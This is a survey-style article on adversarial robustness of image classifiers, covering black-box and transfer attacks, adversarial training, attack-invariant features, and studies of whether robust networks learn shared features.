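# Attack-Invariant and Ensemble-Derived Features for Black-Box Adversarial Robustness

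## Adversarial examples, black-box attacks and transfer between models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, an attacker adds noise that a person would hardly notice, and the classifier then gives a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers first described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013 and have since found it in speech recognition, malware detection and language models.

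Attackers often have no access to a model's internals. Two lines of work try to defend against such attackers. One trains a model to rely on features that stay the same whichever attack produced the input. The other draws robustness from several models, for instance by training on perturbations made against them or by combining their predictions. Both build on adversarial training, an older defence, and use its description of attacks.

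### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an input with true label $y$, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'),\, y)$$

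The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and the norm $p$ determines how to measure it. The L∞ norm limits the change to any single input value, L2 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, L1 limits the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 limits how many values change. Most work on images uses L∞ with ε = 8/255 or close to it. Image files store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels. For example, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

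For a deep network this maximisation has no closed-form solution, so attackers follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε, moving each pixel value in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and, after each, pulls the result back inside the budget:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

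An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, which is harder.

### What the attacker can see

Computing that gradient requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the architecture, weights and loss function, and can therefore compute the gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, so they can't compute the gradient directly and need another approach.

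In a score-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to the model and reads its scores for the possible labels. The scores can replace the missing gradient, because the attacker can keep small changes that lower the true label's score, but this takes many queries. In a decision-based, or label-only, attack, the model returns only its final label. The attacker can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original, checking each time that the label stays wrong.

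A transfer attack needs no outputs from the target. The attacker runs a white-box attack on another model, the surrogate, and submits the result to the target in the hope that both models make the same mistake. This is hard for the operator of a deployed model to defend against. Hiding the scores, limiting the number of queries or watching for suspicious bursts of queries may hinder the two query-based attacks, but a transfer attack can consist of a single ordinary-looking input. The attacker doesn't necessarily need the training data either, since earlier work had shown that a surrogate can be trained on the target's predictions. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, regard white-box security as the stronger goal, which developers ideally want, and black-box security as a reasonable and more tractable aim for deployed models.

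It is less obvious why the same perturbation should fool two separately trained networks. An early explanation, from 2015, was that the perturbation lines up with the models' weight vectors. This was based on experiments with small images. Klause and Bunzel (2025) recount in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* that work from 2017 found the explanation fails for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Another explanation is that the networks rely on some of the same features.

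### How well attacks transfer

Published success rates are hard to compare because new attacks are usually tested against different rivals and under different settings. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran around a hundred attacks under one protocol. They used 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and an L∞ budget of 16/255, and in most runs they built the perturbation on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The targets included other convolutional networks, such as VGG-16, and vision transformers, such as ViT and Swin, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another. The table gives the percentage of images that each target misclassified in five of their untargeted runs.

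| Attack | Surrogate | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| The same with momentum | ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| MEF | ResNet-50 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 |
| Momentum attack on an ensemble | Four convolutional networks | (a surrogate) | 32.2 | 65.3 | 43.4 |

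Iterated FGSM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images but ViT on only 7.5%. Single-step FGSM fools ResNet-50 on 49.2% and ViT on 11.9%. The iterated attack transfers less well because it overfits to quirks of the surrogate, and much of the later progress comes from preventing this. Momentum carries past gradients into each new step. MEF looks for perturbations in flat regions of the loss, where a small further change doesn't make the attack fail, and OPS uses gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. Attacks built on a convolutional network used to have little effect on transformers, but this is no longer true of the best current methods.

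Two features of the protocol make the attacks look somewhat stronger. The budget is twice the usual 8/255, and the success rate counts every misclassified image, including any that the target would have got wrong without an attack. This second feature matters most in the last column, where the success rate hardly changes between the weakest attack and the momentum attack, so most of those 40% are probably ordinary errors. OPS still raises the rate to 60.9%, though the adversarially trained model held up best against it among the five defences compared.

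The last row of the table shows an ensemble-based transfer attack, which builds one perturbation against several surrogates at once. With surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_K$ and weights $w_k$, usually equal, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(x'),\, y\Big)$$

The first ensemble attacks averaged the models' predicted probabilities, and later ones combined their raw scores or their losses. A perturbation that fools four networks at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. With the same momentum attack, going from one convolutional surrogate to four raised the success rate from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. Wang and colleagues' own results give little support to their conclusion that methods which adjust the weights or regularise the gradients beat plain averaging. On ViT, the four methods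 they cite for it scored between 23.9% and 33.0%, against 32.2% for plain averaging. A method that samples many variants of a surrogate did clearly better, at 53.7%.

Targeted attacks, which try to make the model output a particular wrong label, transfer far less than untargeted ones. On ViT, the plain ensemble attack scored 0.0% in the targeted setting, and the best attack in the comparison scored 41.5%.

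Transfer also depends on the choice of surrogate. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that perturbations built on transformers transferred better than those built on convolutional networks to two other architectures, Mixer and ResMLP. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 convolutional and transformer models and found that adversarially trained models make better surrogates than standard ones, so a developer who publishes a robust model also gives attackers a better surrogate. Similarity between networks only partly predicts the risk. Klause and Bunzel tried to predict transfer success from how similarly pairs of convolutional networks respond to the same images. Their predictor was over 90% accurate for the black-box attacks and for one family of white-box attacks, but results varied considerably across other subsets of the data.

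### Adversarial training

The standard baseline defence is to train the model on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training of the weights θ on the images it produces. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD on each image from a random starting point, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The attack has to run again each time because the weights have changed. With ten PGD steps per image, training takes about ten times as much computation as usual, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). A common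 variant, TRADES, computes the loss on clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on each image and its perturbed copy.

Mądry and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 pixel levels. Their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a white-box PGD attack of twenty steps. Transfer attacks did much less damage, leaving accuracy at 64.2% when the surrogate was an independently trained copy of the robust network and 86.0% when it was a copy trained only on clean images. With the methods of 2017, an attacker therefore gained far more from a robust surrogate than from an ordinary one, which barely reduced accuracy. This fits the later finding in *Defense That Attacks*.

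Robust training lowers accuracy on clean images. The same network reached 95.2% with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with standard models of the same architecture and found that the robust models scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It can overestimate the share for which no adversarial example exists within the budget, because a weak attack may miss examples that exist. Evaluators therefore combine attacks. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack, which runs a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks in sequence. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack to 73.71% by using more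 compute and better synthetic training data. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that this model got wrong, so 100% is probably not the right ceiling at this budget.

Ranking defences at a single perturbation budget can also be misleading. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε around the leaderboard's reference value for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

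An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *RobustBench* invites such attacks as a further check, since developers may otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

Gradient masking occurs when a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients are a poor guide to finding them. Tramèr and colleagues found it in an ImageNet model trained on single-step attacks. The model misclassified 26.6% of adversarial examples computed from its own gradients and 36.3% of those computed from a different, undefended network. A black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box attack is a warning sign of gradient masking, because the white-box attacker has strictly more information.

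### Attacks outside the training set

Adversarial training protects against the kind of perturbation used in training, but often gives little protection against other kinds. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 model on L∞ attacks with ε = 4/255. Its accuracy was 71.0% under L∞ attacks, but fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an L∞ and an L1 perturbation for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an L∞ perturbation and a small rotation and shift.

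They also proved that the conflict is unavoidable in a simple setting. Suppose an input has one strong feature that usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label. An L∞ attacker can shift every weak feature enough to reverse its correlation with the label, but can barely move the strong feature. An L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature, but this uses up the whole budget. A model therefore has to use the strong feature to resist the L∞ attacker and the weak features to resist the L1 attacker. No classifier can have an average error rate below one half across the two attacks. They note that real data are far more complex, and the conflict is milder on CIFAR-10. Training on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image gave 61.1% accuracy against an attacker free to choose either, while separately trained models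 suggested an upper limit of 66.2%. But each added attack type makes training take more computation, and the developer has to know the attack types in advance.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measures how well models withstand attacks they were not trained on. It uses six such attacks, including L1 noise, elastic warping, and artificial fog and snow that an optimiser places where they do most harm. Each model is scored relative to what training directly on the attack can achieve, which is set at 100. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, raising the L∞ training budget from 4 to 32 pixel levels lifted the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average score against the six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Past a certain point, harder training on one attack made the model worse against others. Training on L2 attacks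 did better, but its best average was 50.7, about half of what direct training can achieve.

The same difficulty arises in malware detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trained detectors against PGD and against MalGuise, an attack designed for malware. Training on MalGuise did not protect against PGD, and training on PGD did not consistently protect against MalGuise. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) argues that later attempts to cover several threats with one model, through new losses, larger networks or ensembles, have brought limited gains, and that the larger networks and ensembles need too many resources for practical use.

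## The case for features that stay the same across attacks and models

Some researchers have tried to defend against unseen attacks by changing which features the model relies on. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to leave most of an image's content intact, so a photograph of a cat still shows whiskers and ears after the attack. People classify the image by that content. A model that used only the content that survives every attack should therefore also classify the image correctly, even under attacks invented after it was trained.

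Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, borrow the idea from research on face recognition. People recognise a face under an expression they have never seen because "our brain is good at extracting invariant facial features". Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, repeat the comparison and add that someone who knows cats and tigers can tell that a lynx belongs to the same family, because "humans are good at extracting invariant features in cats". These analogies make it plausible that adversarial examples contain usable invariant features, but not that a network trained on a few attacks will find them, because attackers choose perturbations that fool the model, while people don't choose facial expressions to prevent recognition.

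The argument for features that stay the same across models comes from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which hypothesizes that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. This means that classifiers trained separately on the same data are more likely to share them. Many small patterns in a picture of a dog may predict "dog" equally well, and two classifiers may pick up different ones. A robust feature probably reflects a more general property of the data, so both classifiers should learn it. If this is right, a developer could find robust features by looking for those that many models share.

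### Two definitions of invariance

Let $P_a$ be the distribution of images and their true labels after attack $a$, counting "no attack" as one of the attacks, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the feature that a model computes from image $x$. Distributional invariance requires the feature to have the same distribution under any two attacks $a$ and $b$:

$$P_a(\Phi(x)) = P_b(\Phi(x))$$

Predictive invariance requires the label to have the same distribution once the feature is known:

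$$P_a(y \mid \Phi(x)) = P_b(y \mid \Phi(x))$$

A feature can have distributional invariance without predictive invariance, or the reverse. Suppose half the images show cats and half show dogs, and a feature equals 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. An attack that swaps the two values leaves the feature's distribution unchanged, at half ones and half zeros, but makes every prediction based on it wrong. Only predictive invariance rules this out. Suppose instead that fog hides the ears in half the photographs, cats and dogs alike. A feature that records the ears as pointed, floppy or hidden will take the value "hidden" more often, which breaks distributional invariance, but pointed ears, where visible, still indicate a cat as reliably as before.

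A feature that is the same for every image meets both definitions but is useless, so each definition must also require that the feature predict the label. Zhou and colleagues seek distributional invariance by making it hard to tell from their network's features which attack produced the image.

Both definitions come from domain generalisation, the problem of training a model on data from several sources, such as hospitals, so that it works on a source not seen in training. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, sort earlier methods by the kind of invariance they seek. Zhang and colleagues explicitly link domain generalisation to adversarial examples by treating each attack as a source, or domain, and an unseen attack as a new domain. They describe the connection as an intuition without a rigorous proof. It also leaves out an advantage the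 attacker has, since an attacker chooses inputs to make the model fail and a new hospital doesn't choose its patients that way.

### Robust and non-robust features in real images

The proposal assumes that images contain some features that survive attacks and others that don't, and that ordinary training picks up both. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label, and γ-robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation δ in an allowed set Δ:

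$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness. Robust usefulness is defined over every perturbation within a budget, whereas attack invariance in practice covers a list of attacks. But robust usefulness is looser than invariance in that it lets a feature shift under attack as long as the feature still points to the right label on average.

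In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded much as it did to the original. The rebuilt image kept the original's label. Features that the robust network did not use came from the unrelated image, so they no longer predicted the label. The researchers then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives percentage accuracy on the normal test images, with L2 budgets.

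| Training method | Training images | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

Changing the images alone closed 56% of the gap to adversarial training at the smaller budget and 31% at the larger one.

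In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough by themselves. They perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class, so a picture that still looked like a cat to a person might be labelled "ship". When the new class was chosen at random, networks trained on these images still classified 63.3% of normal, correctly labelled test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When every class was relabelled as the next one in a fixed order, they got 43.7% right. The second result is stronger evidence that non-robust features are enough, because any robust feature the network learned would have pushed it towards the wrong answer on the test images.

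The results support using features that stay the same across attacks, but they weaken the case for features that stay the same across models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with the fixed order. The better an architecture did on the normal test images, the more often adversarial examples built on a ResNet-50 transferred to it. They conclude that attacks transfer because separately trained models learn similar non-robust features. If so, a developer who looks for features that models share will find some of the ones that transfer attacks exploit.

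Later work suggests that how the models were trained matters. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built robust and non-robust image sets in the same way, but also trained networks on them with three methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden patches of an image. They measured how well a simple classifier worked on the resulting representations, relative to how well it worked when the same method was trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the training methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set with 200 classes, the ratios were 0.67 and 0.13. Adversarial examples built under one training method hardly transferred to networks trained by another. Agreement between models trained by different methods may therefore be better evidence of a robust feature than agreement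 between copies of one model.

Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust images had little robustness under AutoAttack with L∞ perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, report a similar drop under PGD. At ε = 8/255, such a network kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They argue that a robust feature is made up of many non-robust ones, and that a network trained in the ordinary way on the robust images learns those non-robust features again. On this account, robustness depends on how a network computes a feature, so choosing the right training images isn't enough to ensure it.

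### Adversarial examples that exploit no shared feature

Ilyas and colleagues allowed that some adversarial examples might have other causes, and Crawford and colleagues measured how many do. For each attacked network, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' output distributions. They measured the distance between this average on the original image and on the adversarial one, then divided it by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other copies respond as if the image had changed class, so the attack has altered a feature of the data. A score near 0 means that the perturbation works only on the network it was built for, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

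On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 at ε = 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So at 8/255, the usual budget, nearly all of these attacks exploited features that the copies shared. On an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of successful examples at 8/255 still scored below 0.1.

Bugs seem to need a different remedy. Crawford and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but didn't increase the perturbation an attacker needed to alter the shared features. Bugs matter less for transfer attacks, because a perturbation that exploits one fools only the surrogate it was made on. An attacker who can query the target could still find its bugs.

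### A worked example

Suppose a classifier can use one of two features. The invented figures give the percentage of images for which each feature indicates the right label.

| Feature | Clean | Attack A | Attack B | Unseen attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 90 | 90 | 90 | 55 |
| Fragile | 99 | 20 | 40 | 99 |

A developer who trains on clean images picks the fragile feature because it is right on 99% of them, compared with 90% for the stable feature. Adding a few attacked images may not change this choice. If 90% of the training images are clean and 5% come from each of attacks A and B, the fragile feature is right on 0.9 × 99 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 40 = 92.1% of them, which is still more than the stable feature's 90%. A developer who requires invariance picks the stable feature whatever the mixture, because its relation to the label is the same in all three training conditions.

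Attack C then cuts the stable feature's accuracy to 55%, little better than guessing if there are two classes, and leaves the fragile one unchanged. This could happen if the stable feature is an object's outline and the fragile one is its surface texture. A and B would add noise that spoils the texture, and C would bend the outline. The developer couldn't have foreseen this from the training data, because "invariant" meant only "invariant under A and B". Kang and colleagues saw a similar effect with real attacks outside the training set.

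### Ignoring changes that alter the true label

A model can also be too invariant. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies changes within the budget that move an image into another class without changing the model's prediction. For example, a few added strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. If the budget is large enough to allow this, a model that labels every image within it as a 3 must misclassify the 5. Shrinking the budget leaves the model exposed to larger changes that don't affect the meaning. A distance measure that always agreed with human judgement would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself.

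They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each type of perturbation, a program altered 100 digits to resemble another class, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21% of digits with an L∞ limit of 0.3 and 37% with a limit of 0.4. The changes made by hand succeeded on 88% with the limit of 0.4.

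Robust models did worse than an undefended one on the digits whose label had changed. At a budget of 0.3, the undefended network's predictions matched the new human labels on 33% of these digits, while those of a network adversarially trained at that budget matched on none. Another model had a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program at that budget, its predictions matched the original labels on 96% but the human labels on only 63%. On the hand-made ones, they matched the human labels on 12%. The guarantee was correct, but it was based on the assumption that the true label never changes within the budget.

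Requiring the feature to predict the label doesn't prevent this. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well and survives perturbations of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes an 8. Training for attack invariance has the same problem, because each attacked image keeps its old label, so training doesn't penalize the model for ignoring a meaningful change.

One reply is that these budgets are very large, since 0.3 is about 77 levels on the 0–255 scale and the usual budget for colour photographs is 8. This answers part of the objection, but Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit models trained at budgets below 0.1 were more prone to the error than an undefended one. They also cite a study in which changes of 25 levels reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Another reply is to specify which changes are irrelevant. When Tramèr and colleagues added small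 rotations and shifts to the attacks used in training, the models agreed with people more often, though those trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

### Too few attacks to identify the invariant features

The worked example had two features and one unlucky attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues show how general the problem is for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a 2019 method for domain generalisation. IRM looks for features Φ on which a single classifier β is the best possible in each of $E$ training domains:

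$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R_e(\Phi,\beta) \quad \text{subject to}\quad \beta \in \arg\min_{\beta'} R_e(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R_e$ is the expected loss in domain $e$, and the constraint is a form of predictive invariance.

In their model of the data, some features relate to the label $y = \pm 1$ in the same way in every domain. Another $d_e$ features, which they call environmental, follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which may differ between domains. The learner has unlimited data from each training domain but observes only a mixture of all the features. If the mixture is linear, IRM's best solution ignores the environmental features only when there are more than $d_e$ training domains.

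A weighted sum of the environmental features, with weights $p$, has the same best classifier in every training domain if $p \cdot \mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2$ in each domain, for some constant $c$ that is the same in all of them. This gives $E$ equations in $d_e$ unknown weights, which have a solution if $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent. The sum then passes the invariance test and improves accuracy on the training domains, but it may fail in the next domain. Clean images and attacks A and B make three domains, so three environmental features would be enough for the method to accept such a sum.

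With a non-linear mixture, even many domains may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs typical of the training domains and every feature elsewhere. On the training data, it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal predictor. In a sufficiently different domain, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the environmental features there reverse their relation to the label, it can be wrong nearly every time. Attacks on non-robust features are designed to cause this reversal. Training domains that roughly cover all the possible ones would prevent the failure, but ordinary training could then be expected to do just as well. Zhou and colleagues similarly expect the seen attacks to "approximately cover" the unseen ones, and suggest retraining when new attacks differ.

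Defenders of the approach can reply that the non-linear result shows only that a bad solution exists, and training may not reach it. The theorems also concern IRM and closely related objectives, so they don't directly cover methods that seek distributional invariance. And a developer can generate more attacks with more computation, whereas data from another hospital may be impossible to get. But twenty versions of PGD with different step sizes push images in much the same directions, so they add little to what one version provides. Zhang and colleagues hold back one attack in each round of training to simulate an unknown one, although that attack comes from the same pool as the rest.

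## Do robust models learn the same features?

A developer who looks for features that many models share will find robust ones only if robust features are shared more widely than others. Researchers have tested this by training networks to different degrees of robustness and measuring how similar the networks are. The results depend on which images they use and on whether they compare the networks' features or their predictions.

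### Similarity scores

Neurons in two separately trained networks don't correspond one to one, and the networks may not even have the same number of them. Researchers therefore show both networks the same images and record the activations in one layer, usually the penultimate one, which feeds the final classification. This gives a matrix $R$ for the first network, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and a matrix $R'$ for the second. The most widely used score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

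$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

The calculation first subtracts the mean from each column. The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other, and the denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale.

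CKA can be high even when two networks use different features. In *A Better Index of Similarity*, Jones gives the example of one network with a neuron that detects cat ears and another with a neuron that detects cat tails. Photographs that show ears usually show tails too, so the two neurons fire on the same images. To tell the networks apart, a researcher can rebuild the image, much as Ilyas and colleagues did. The researcher starts from a picture of a toucan and adjusts the pixels until the tail network's penultimate layer responds as it does to a cat. This produces a toucan with a cat's tail, on which the ear neuron does not fire, so the similarity score falls.

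Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. On ordinary photographs, the average CKA between them was 0.67, but on rebuilt images it was much lower. (Absolute scores from different studies are hard to compare. Klause and Bunzel, who looked at layers throughout their convolutional networks, got an average of 0.45.)

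Jones and colleagues then varied the robustness of the networks. The more robust an architecture was, the more similar it became to every other architecture, regardless of how robust the other was. They proposed that diverse architectures learn much the same features once a strong enough constraint, such as robustness, limits what they can learn. Later work calls this the modified universality hypothesis. If it is true, researchers could learn about all robust networks by studying one.

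### The shared-invariance test

If two images look identical to one network, do they also look identical to another? Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, turned this question into a score. For each image $x$, they start from random pixels and adjust them until a reference network $m_1$ responds to the new image $x'$ almost as it does to $x$:

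$$\frac{\|m_1(x') - m_1(x)\|_2}{\|m_1(x)\|_2} \le \delta$$

They then show the original images $X$ and the rebuilt images $X'$ to a second network, $m_2$, and compute the CKA between its two sets of activations, averaged over $k$ rebuilt batches:

$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'} \mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big)$$

A score near 1 means that the second network also responds to the original and rebuilt images in the same way. Swapping the networks can change the score. For instance, a network that gives the same output for every image shares all the invariances of any other network, but the other network doesn't share all the invariances of the first. STIR differs slightly from Jones's measure, although he describes them as the same. STIR compares one network's responses to the original and rebuilt images, while Jones's measure compares two networks' responses to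 the rebuilt images.

Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, either normally or adversarially with an L2 budget of 1. The ranges in the table cover both choices of reference network.

| Pair | CKA on original images | Shared invariance | Worst-case shared invariance | Same prediction on rebuilt images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
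| Both ordinary | 0.97 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.06–0.09 | 35–52 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.08–0.10 | 89–90 |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41–0.51 | 0.05–0.07 | 14–56 |

The two ordinary networks were slightly more alike than the two robust ones when compared by CKA on the original images, but the robust pair scored much higher on the shared-invariance test. In the mixed pair, the shared-invariance score was 0.51 with the robust network as the reference and 0.41 with the ordinary one. Jones and colleagues also found an asymmetric overlap between robust and ordinary networks. Adversarial training also raised shared invariance between different architectures, and even between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

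For the worst-case column, Nanda and colleagues searched for images that the reference network represents alike but the other network represents as differently as possible. Scores fell close to zero even for two robust networks. They set this version aside as too pessimistic for comparing models, but attackers look for worst cases. However, the rebuilt images needn't resemble the originals, so the scores don't measure what an attacker could do within a perturbation budget.

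A further experiment by Nanda and colleagues fits less well with the idea that robust networks converge, because it suggests that similarly robust networks can be invariant to different changes in the input. They trained ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART. The three networks had similar clean and robust accuracy, but their shared invariance was mostly around 0.5, and only TRADES and standard adversarial training matched more closely.

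### Slightly robust surrogates

Targeted transfer attacks are another way to compare features. If a perturbation makes two networks predict the same wrong label, they probably use some of the same information in the same way. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) built targeted attacks on ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in the L2 budget of their adversarial training. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, gave each a random target class and allowed L∞ changes of up to 16/255. The table shows how often four undefended networks predicted the target class. The last, CLIP, was trained to match images with captions.

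| Attacked network | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained at ε = 0.1 | Surrogate trained at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Training the surrogate with a very small perturbation budget nearly doubled the attack success rate on VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. For the convolutional targets, a surrogate trained with a budget of about 0.1 worked best, and more robust surrogates did worse.

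Springer and colleagues tested whether the attacks carried over whole sets of features or just a label. They perturbed 990 images so that the surrogate's penultimate layer responded to each as it did to one of ten target images. They then measured the cosine similarity between the attacked network's responses to the perturbed image and to its target. On VGG-16, the similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with a slightly robust one trained at 0.1, and 0.33 with a highly robust one trained at 5. On ViT, the corresponding values were 0.07, 0.21 and 0.09. They conclude that slightly robust networks use features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, while two ordinary networks may overlap little. They suggest that highly robust networks ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary ones rely on.

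This fits poorly with the claim by Jones and colleagues that a more robust network is more similar to every other network, including ordinary ones. But the tests differ. Springer and colleagues limited the perturbation to 16 pixel levels, and a very robust surrogate's output is harder to change within that limit, so some of the decline may come from weaker attacks on the surrogate itself.

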